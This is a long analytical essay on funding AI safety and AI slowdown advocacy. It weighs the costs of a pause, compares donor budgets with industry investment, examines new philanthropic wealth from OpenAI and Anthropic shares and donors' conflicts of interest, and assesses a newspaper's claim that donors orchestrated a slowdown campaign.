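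| Chips and methods | 6 times |
| Chips only | 2 times |
| Neither | No jump |

In the first case, the ban gives the world a year with less capable AI, but soon after it ends, developers catch up to where they would have been without it. They also skip the intermediate models they would have released, which might have revealed new dangers while the dangers were still small.

The jump is this large only if the ban doesn't affect the chip supply or research, ends all at once, and lets developers immediately use what they have saved up. Each of these conditions is doubtful. Companies may buy fewer chips if they can't use them to train new models. Researchers often have to test a method on a large model, which they couldn't do during a ban. Computing time also can't be stored, because a chip that sits idle for a year loses that year's work and is a year closer to being obsolete.

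In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group, looked for other technologies that had stalled and then quickly caught up with their old trend, and found no clear example. This is weak evidence about AI, because few technologies have stopped for legal reasons while the means to improve them kept growing.

OpenAI's later actions also weakened its argument. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. If it had been worried mainly about a stock of unused chips, it would have had reason to build fewer data centres.

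A slowdown can avoid most of the problem if it ends gradually. Governments could raise a limit on computing power in small steps, and a waiting period between models would never let much of that power build up. The argument is stronger against a simple ban with an end date, such as the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's letter proposed. It could also apply to the decades-long halt that Barnett and Scher want the world to be able to impose, which is one reason their plan would need to cover chips and research methods too. Even a sudden jump might be acceptable if researchers had used the time to learn how to control the more powerful models.

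### What a year's delay costs

Andreessen is right that delaying AI can lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year, and a year's delay would mean losing any whom better AI would have saved. Whether the delay is justified depends on whether it reduces the risk of catastrophe enough to outweigh those deaths.

If a delay costs L lives, and a catastrophe would kill C people, the delay saves more lives than it costs when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than L ÷ C. With 8.2 billion people alive, this gives:

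| Lives lost to a year's delay | Fall in risk needed if a catastrophe would kill everyone | Fall in risk needed if it would kill 1% of people |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 (1% of a year's deaths) | 0.007 percentage points | 0.7 points |
| 3 million (5%) | 0.04 points | 4 points |
| 60 million (all of them) | 0.7 points | 73 points |

If AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, the low end of what the typical AI researcher estimates, and a year's delay cuts that chance by a tenth, the risk falls by half a percentage point. That reduction easily justifies the delay if the delay results in 3 million deaths, but not if AI would have prevented every death that year. If a catastrophe would kill only 1% of people, the same reduction doesn't justify the delay in either case. In Gan's model, a rule that allows a year's delay cuts the risk by 28 percentage points, but only because the model starts from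 a 75% risk.

The table includes only people alive now. If the generations that extinction would prevent also matter, a much smaller fall in risk is enough.

The same reasoning applies to money. If a year's delay cost the world $3 trillion, it would never be worthwhile just to prevent a $100 billion accident, even if the delay were certain to work. An accident of that size would still count as catastrophic in the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues. So people who fear such accidents should prefer cheap precautions to a long delay.

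The economist Charles Jones weighed growth against the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In one example, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but adds a 1% chance of extinction each year. If people keep valuing extra wealth highly, they should use the AI for about forty years, accepting roughly a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra wealth soon matters much less to them, they should accept very little risk. But if AI also makes people live much longer, even those who soon care much less about extra wealth should accept a good deal more risk. The case against delay is therefore stronger when it rests on saving lives than on growth.

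Nick Bostrom, who helped develop the 2013 racing model, takes this argument furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since without it everyone alive will eventually die. Considering only the interests of people alive now, he finds that even a high risk is often worth taking. Yet in many of his scenarios, the best course is to move quickly towards very capable AI and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

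The harm a delay does depends on what it stops. Rodriguez points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could still use the existing ones, which could transform medicine and science. New drugs would also need trials and factories however quickly AI designed them, so delaying a model by a year might delay a cure by less than a year. But Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. If so, a year's delay could postpone up to ten years' worth of discoveries at the usual pace.

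This objection applies most strongly to measures that restrict all use of AI. Blocking a data centre, for example, can deprive a hospital of the computing it needs to run an existing model that nobody considers catastrophic. A limit on training more powerful models does not affect such uses. But even that limit is worthwhile only if the risk falls while it lasts, so donors who push for a delay also need to fund safety research during it.

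## Whether donors have enough money and enough independence

Donors need a lot of money if they want both to delay dangerous AI and to fund research that makes use of the extra time. They have far less than the companies they hope to slow, and much of the money they expect to gain in the next few years would come from shares in AI developers.

### How the sums compare

Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, lists 13 funders of AI safety, with what they gave in 2025 and are expected to give in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the total expected for 2026.

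| What the money is for | Amount |
|---|---|
| Investment planned by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | About $725 billion |
| AI safety giving expected from the 13 funders, 2026 | About $1.85 billion |
| AI safety giving by the same funders, 2025 | About $570 million |
| Public First Action's fundraising before the 2026 midterms | $80 million |

Tom's Hardware added up the first figure after the four companies reported their first-quarter results. The companies therefore planned to invest about $2 billion a day, more than these donors expected to give to AI safety in a year.

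Some of the 2026 estimates are rough. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, another version of the list, doubles Longview's growth from the first half of the year, according to its footnotes. Some gifts may also be counted twice because one funder gives through another, though Manifund doubts this matters much.

Nobody publishes a reliable total for spending on advocacy to slow AI down. The former employee of the Center for AI Policy guessed that direct advocacy received 2.5% of AI safety spending. If that share still holds, direct advocacy gets about $46 million of the $1.85 billion. Public First Action alone raised more than that, $80 million, which is about what the four companies invest in an hour. But half of it came from Anthropic, and the stricter rules the group wants would not necessarily slow anyone.

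AI safety also gets little philanthropic money compared with other dangers. Coefficient Giving estimates that donors gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024.

Comparing donors' money with the companies' investment reveals little about whether donors have enough, because donors are paying for rules and information. These cost much less than outbuilding the developers or buying up their chips, which would take hundreds of billions of dollars. For example, two METR researchers and one from Redwood uncovered the scale of the Hugging Face attack after six days at OpenAI. A few staff at an advocacy group can help write a state law that every large developer must follow.

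It is fairer to compare donors' money with what the industry spends on politics. Technology and AI companies spent $109 million on lobbying in 2025, about 0.015% of the investment planned for 2026. In the midterms, Public First reported spending more than Leading the Future did.

But that balance could change quickly. A tenth of 1% of $725 billion is $725 million, more than eleven times what Public First spent on the midterms. The companies may also become more willing to spend on politics as they invest more, since a slowdown would leave their expensive data centres earning less than planned. So donors can compete in politics partly because the companies have so far spent much less than they could.

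Donors are at a clearer disadvantage when they want to hire the same people as AI developers do. They can pay an experienced AI researcher well, but they can't offer shares that might make the researcher rich.

### The forecast of $40 billion a year

Donors may soon have much more to give. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026), who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, added up the charitable wealth likely to come from OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $220 billion in May 2026, and pledges by Anthropic's founders and employees made up most of the rest.

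Her total was about $370 billion. If the owners gave away 10% of it each year, charities would receive $37 billion. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, rounds this to "$40-ish billion dollars a year" in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, but less than a tenth of what Americans already give to charity.

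Both the 10% and the $370 billion are doubtful. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich points out that wealthy people have tended to give away only 1% to 1.5% a year, even after public efforts to make them more generous. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5%.

| Share of $370 billion given each year | Yearly giving |
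|---|---|
| 1.5% | $5.6 billion |
| 5% | $18.5 billion |
| 10% | $37 billion |

Reich's rate may be too low here because it describes wealthy people in general, while some of the $370 billion already belongs to a charity. He also says the forecast could be too low because donors who expect AI to bring abundance within ten or twenty years should want to give their money away before then, while people still need it.

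Reich's main worry is donor-advised funds. Donors get the full tax deduction when they put money into such a fund, but there is no legal deadline for the money to reach a working charity. The firms that manage the funds earn fees on whatever stays in them. Berger replied that these funds pay out around 20% a year on average, much more than foundations do. Reich answered that some people leave their money in the funds for a lifetime, which the average doesn't show.

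The founders' pledges also have no legal force. Anthropic's stock-market filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026), and the founders have not settled when, how much or to whom they will give. Since 2010 many wealthy people have made a similar promise by signing the Giving Pledge, a public commitment to donate most of their fortunes, but two advisers to technology donors wrote in Fortune (2026) that "follow-through looks underwhelming".

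The value of the shares can change within days. TechCrunch estimated that Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, its employees' pledged shares and the company's matching gifts were together worth $156 billion when the stock traded at about $95. Two trading days later the stock closed at $87.64, and Canelakes calculated that the total had fallen to $144 billion. The $12 billion difference is more than six times what the 13 funders expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

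Even so, a very large sum remained after the drop, not counting the founders' pledges. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to lose much of their value before the assets fell below Ransohoff's estimate. It is harder to predict how quickly donors will give the money and what share will go to AI safety.

*AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of these flows, estimates that AI safety in a strict sense would get about $6.84 billion a year. That is less than a fifth of the headline forecast but more than three times the 2026 total. The model counts money from only two sources, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, and forecasts little from either before 2028. Both sources depend on the price of AI shares, so a crash could shrink them at the same time.

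Very little of this money may go towards slowing the race. Neither the OpenAI Foundation nor Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund will pay for election campaigns, and the owners have many other interests. For example, one of Anthropic's founders plans to give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children, according to KSL. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) predicts that the new wealth won't transform philanthropy as much as people think. That seems a sensible planning assumption for advocacy groups that want a slowdown.

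### Why some donors want to spend now

Some people who work on AI safety want donors who already have money to give it away before the new fortunes arrive. They argue that a dollar given in 2026 can do more than one given in 2028, because Congress may settle its approach to AI in the meantime, new researchers need a couple of years to become useful, and a new organisation needs time to earn officials' trust. If very capable AI arrives by 2028, later gifts may come too late to matter.

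Suppose each doubling of the field's yearly budget does the same amount of good. An extra dollar then does half as much good when the budget is twice as large. If the budget rises from $1.85 billion in 2026 to about $8.7 billion in 2028, an extra dollar in 2028 does only about a fifth as much good as one in 2026. A donor who waited those two years would have to turn each dollar into almost five to do the same amount of good, and very few investments grow that fast.

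If the new money doesn't arrive, an extra dollar will do as much good in 2028 as in 2026. Donors who wait until then might also learn which limits on AI can be checked and which candidates kept their promises. But donors who give in 2026 would lose little beyond that knowledge and two years of investment returns.

The case for giving early is stronger for some purposes than for others. Large funders tend to expand groups that already exist, so a donor who starts a group now may determine which groups those funders can choose from later. Money for lobbying is scarce because donors get no tax deduction for it. Direct gifts to candidates are also useful, but the law limits each person to $7,000 per candidate across the primary and general elections.

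But more money does not necessarily produce more good work. Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world choose AI safety grants. If they had $1.85 billion a year to give away, each would handle $31 million to $62 million on average, and with $8.7 billion a year, at least $145 million. They also have to find founders and help design projects, so they could not keep up without hiring many more people or vetting grants much less.

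Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its giving. But he added that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. The shortage of projects is harder to solve, because hiring more grantmakers only helps if they have good projects to fund.

New donors may not want a large staff. Reich has found that rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, give everything away within their lifetimes and employ few people. He thinks they can usually have only two of the three, unless they give the money to an organisation that already employs grantmakers, such as Coefficient Giving.

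Experiments on campaigning suggest that additional advertising in a general election probably changes few votes. Elections still tempt donors in a hurry, because television advertising can absorb almost any sum within weeks. A donor who can't find a good project this year may do better to promise a new group several years of funding, so that its founders can leave their jobs now even though most of the money will arrive later.

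### What donors own in AI companies

Many of the donors who could pay for a slowdown own shares in companies that would have to slow down.

| Donor | Known stake | When the donor can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Anthropic shares worth about $500 million in November 2025 | Already in a non-profit vehicle |
| Jaan Tallinn | Bought Anthropic shares in 2021 | Unclear |
| Anthropic's founders | About 10% of Anthropic, or $150 billion at the offer price | Partly from spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
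| Anthropic's employees | About $23 billion in pledged shares | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI, worth about $220 billion in May 2026 | OpenAI has not yet listed its shares |

Forbes India reports that Moskovitz, Tuna and their foundation own none of OpenAI, and that their Anthropic stake was small compared with the rest of their money. Moskovitz had about $11 billion of his own, and Good Ventures held roughly another $10 billion. Anthropic is now worth several times as much as it was then, so the stake is probably worth well over $1 billion if the vehicle that held it has kept it. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, now Meta, which also builds AI models. Any Meta shares he still owns could create a larger conflict of interest than the Anthropic stake.

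Tallinn also invested early in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. It isn't clear from public reports how much of Anthropic he still owns.

The estimate for the founders' stake comes from The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). WGCU reported that the founders together sold more than 23 million shares in the listing. At $83 each, those shares brought in about $1.9 billion before tax. The founders therefore already have about as much cash as the 13 funders expected to give to AI safety in 2026, although nobody has said how they will use it.

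The listing affects the conflict of interest in two ways. Once the restrictions on selling end, owners can exchange their Anthropic shares for assets that don't depend on AI. Until then, they can watch the value of their future gifts change with each piece of news. Employees and founders will be in that position for much of 2027, while the new Congress considers laws that could slow Anthropic down.

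### How a slowdown could shrink the money behind it

If a law slows AI developers and their share prices fall, donors who own those shares have less to give. How much this might influence a donor depends on how large the stake is compared with the grants.

Suppose a $20 million campaign would make a strict law one percentage point more likely, and the law would cut the price of AI shares by 30%. A donor with $1 billion of these shares would lose an average of $3 million by funding the campaign, which adds 15% to its cost. Anthropic's founders, who together own about $150 billion of shares, would lose $450 million, more than twenty times the cost of the campaign. If they kept their pledges to donate, charities would bear 80% of that loss, but a founder who cares about those charities would still have a reason not to fund the campaign.

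The law might also raise the value of the donor's shares. A rule that newcomers find hard to meet could protect the leading developers, and less racing could lower their costs. In that case, the shares would bias the donor towards rules that suit incumbents.

Tallinn argues that AI shares pay off when safety work is most urgent. Conversely, if AI slows down, donors have less money, but the problem is also less urgent. This is a good reason for a careful donor to own some AI shares. But owning them still creates a temptation to avoid campaigns that would lower their price, and the donor may give in without noticing.

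The groups that investigate developers could also come to depend financially on those developers' success. Stan makes this argument about Redwood Research, which received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood's current funding comes mainly from an older fortune, so this is a warning about the next few years, not a description of the July inquiry. If AI shares fell sharply, donors might cut funding for outside testing just when developers were also looking for savings.

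### Whether holdings have influenced grants

The most direct accusation comes from a PauseAI campaigner, who claims in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that Open Philanthropy gave "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for refusing to explore pause policy or advocacy. The campaigner believes the funder lied to serve Anthropic's interests, but offers no document to show it. Readers can't judge the reasons themselves from the post.

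Elmore (2024), the founder of PauseAI US, wrote in *AMA PauseAI US needs money* that the group got nothing in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2024 round, after several smaller grants from the fund. The group then had only enough money to last until the end of the year. Elmore did not report why the fund turned it down.

Anthropic shares do not seem to decide such cases, since Tallinn has supported groups that want to stop or strictly limit AI. His fund backed the Center for AI Policy, which wanted government licensing, and offered to match gifts to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the world to be able to halt development. It also supported PauseAI US, though it later turned the group down. Good Ventures has given money to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which publicly criticised Anthropic's draft bill.

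Large funders had political and legal reasons for avoiding the strictest advocates, and Tuna's comparison with nuclear power suggests that she sincerely fears too much regulation. Good Ventures also declines some work that has nothing to do with Anthropic's profits. For example, Coefficient Giving thinks some conservative groups working on AI policy could be useful but may not suit Good Ventures.

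These examples make it unlikely that donors are simply protecting share prices, but they can't rule out a less visible influence. An advocacy group that expects a funder to dislike a pause may never ask for money, so there would be no refusal for researchers to study. Personal ties may also matter more than shares, and moving shares to a non-profit doesn't remove them. When Open Philanthropy announced its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Holden Karnofsky lived in the same house as Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later co-founded Anthropic.

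Concentrated funding is a problem even if no funder has a bad motive. When one organisation supplies more than half of a field's money, its honest mistakes affect almost everyone in it. Coefficient Giving admits it was slow to see how much advances in AI had raised the value of technical safety work. It was glad that a smaller fund was already paying for some of that work.

### The charge that donors orchestrated the slowdown

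In October 2026 The Stanford Review made the much broader accusation that people linked to effective altruism had planned a campaign to win public support for government action to slow AI, using the Hugging Face incident, the employees' letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

The newspaper bases part of its case on the order of events. OpenAI and Hugging Face described the break-in on 21 July. Two days later, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte introduced an amended FRONTIER Act. The employees' letter, the outside investigation, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay had all followed by 12 September. At most of these steps, the newspaper found someone connected to effective altruism through a past job, grant or friendship.

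Some of these connections are real. Open Philanthropy has disclosed that Amodei and Christiano once shared a house, and Coefficient Giving funds Redwood. Other claims are wrong or misleading. Tallinn is not the sole founder and leader of the Future of Life Institute. The newspaper says that Lieu and Obernolte took donations from Anthropic, but federal law bars companies from giving to candidates, so any lawful gifts must have come from employees or a political committee they fund.

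The claim about the investigation is even weaker. OpenAI itself brought in METR and Redwood, as Smith also reports, and it would be unlikely to join a plot to slow itself down.

The newspaper's best evidence is about Coxon. It reports that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation online, and that an Encode lawyer was among the first to share the announcement. Coxon's account was less than a week old and had no followers. If these details are right, somebody planned the publicity. But people who resign in protest often speak to a reporter first, so the planning doesn't show that a donor paid him, told him what to say or persuaded him to leave.

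No document in the article shows anyone planning the campaign before the break-in. An organised network would respond quickly to an incident it had long predicted, even without a plot, so speed alone can't distinguish a plot from preparation. The donors had spent years paying for groups that could draft bills and investigate accidents, so some response from those groups was to be expected when an accident happened.

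Berger had already rejected a related suspicion in September, when he told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He said Coefficient Giving had less personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI than others did, and that companies should not regulate themselves. Berger has an interest in denying the suspicion, but Coefficient Giving's support for critics of Anthropic makes his denial somewhat more credible.

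The connections still matter to anyone judging how widely experts agree. If the group that helped with a letter, the group that investigated an accident and the group that advised Congress all depend on the same few donors, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated groups. Readers can take this into account only if the groups say clearly who pays them.

### Making the money more independent

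Selling the shares is the simplest remedy. It doesn't slow the developer, but the donor no longer loses money by funding advocacy for a law that would. The donor does give up the chance of having more money if AI advances quickly. And a donor who puts the proceeds in an ordinary index fund will still own a good deal of the AI industry, because technology companies make up so much of the stock market.

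A non-profit vehicle like Moskovitz and Tuna's removes only part of the donors' financial interest in Anthropic. They can no longer get richer from the company, but the vehicle will have less to give if Anthropic's shares fall. The vehicle's name is not public, according to KSL, so outsiders can't see whether it has sold anything. A blind trust would make donors more independent, since its trustee could sell without telling them. But they would know what the trust held at first, and would stay aware of their interest until they could assume the trustee had sold. A promise to sell a fixed proportion of the shares every quarter, whatever the news, would be easier for outsiders to check.

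Donors could also let somebody else choose the grants. An Anthropic employee might give money for AI policy to a grantmaker that owns no AI shares and can't consult the employee. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but most new donors would probably choose among the same few advisers, which would add to the concentration of funding decisions. Berger expects well under half of the new money to follow the lead of existing organisations such as his.

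Coefficient Giving has tried to bring in donors other than Good Ventures. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that these donors provided more than $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. Much of their interest was in subjects other than AI safety. Forbes India describes two funds that other billionaires helped start, one to reduce lead poisoning and one to promote economic growth. The $200 million is therefore a poor measure of how independent AI safety funding has become.

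Recipients can also protect themselves. Many of Coefficient Giving's main grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. If a group sets its limit at half, each dollar from another donor lets it accept one from Good Ventures. That makes independent donors unusually valuable, but a group that can't find one must stay small or break its own rule. Evaluators have an even stronger reason to be selective. METR, for example, would have trouble convincing people that it was independent of OpenAI if it took the OpenAI Foundation's money.

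Small donors have the fewest conflicts of interest, because hardly any own enough AI stock for it to matter. They can also support groups that large funders avoid. *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024) describes one donor's decision to change where to give after concluding that advocacy for a pause or slowdown was more promising than technical research. A thousand people who each gave a candidate the legal maximum would provide $7 million in direct contributions, which super PACs cannot make.

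Replacing Anthropic's $40 million gift to Public First Action with small donations would take 400,000 people giving $100 each. There is little sign of such a movement so far. The *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that AI's growing prominence has not yet brought in much money from people new to the cause. Until it does, a group that refuses every donor with a stake in AI will usually have a very small budget. It may be more practical for donors with large AI holdings to pay for tests and technical research, whose results others can check, and leave campaigns for a slowdown to donors with less to lose from one.
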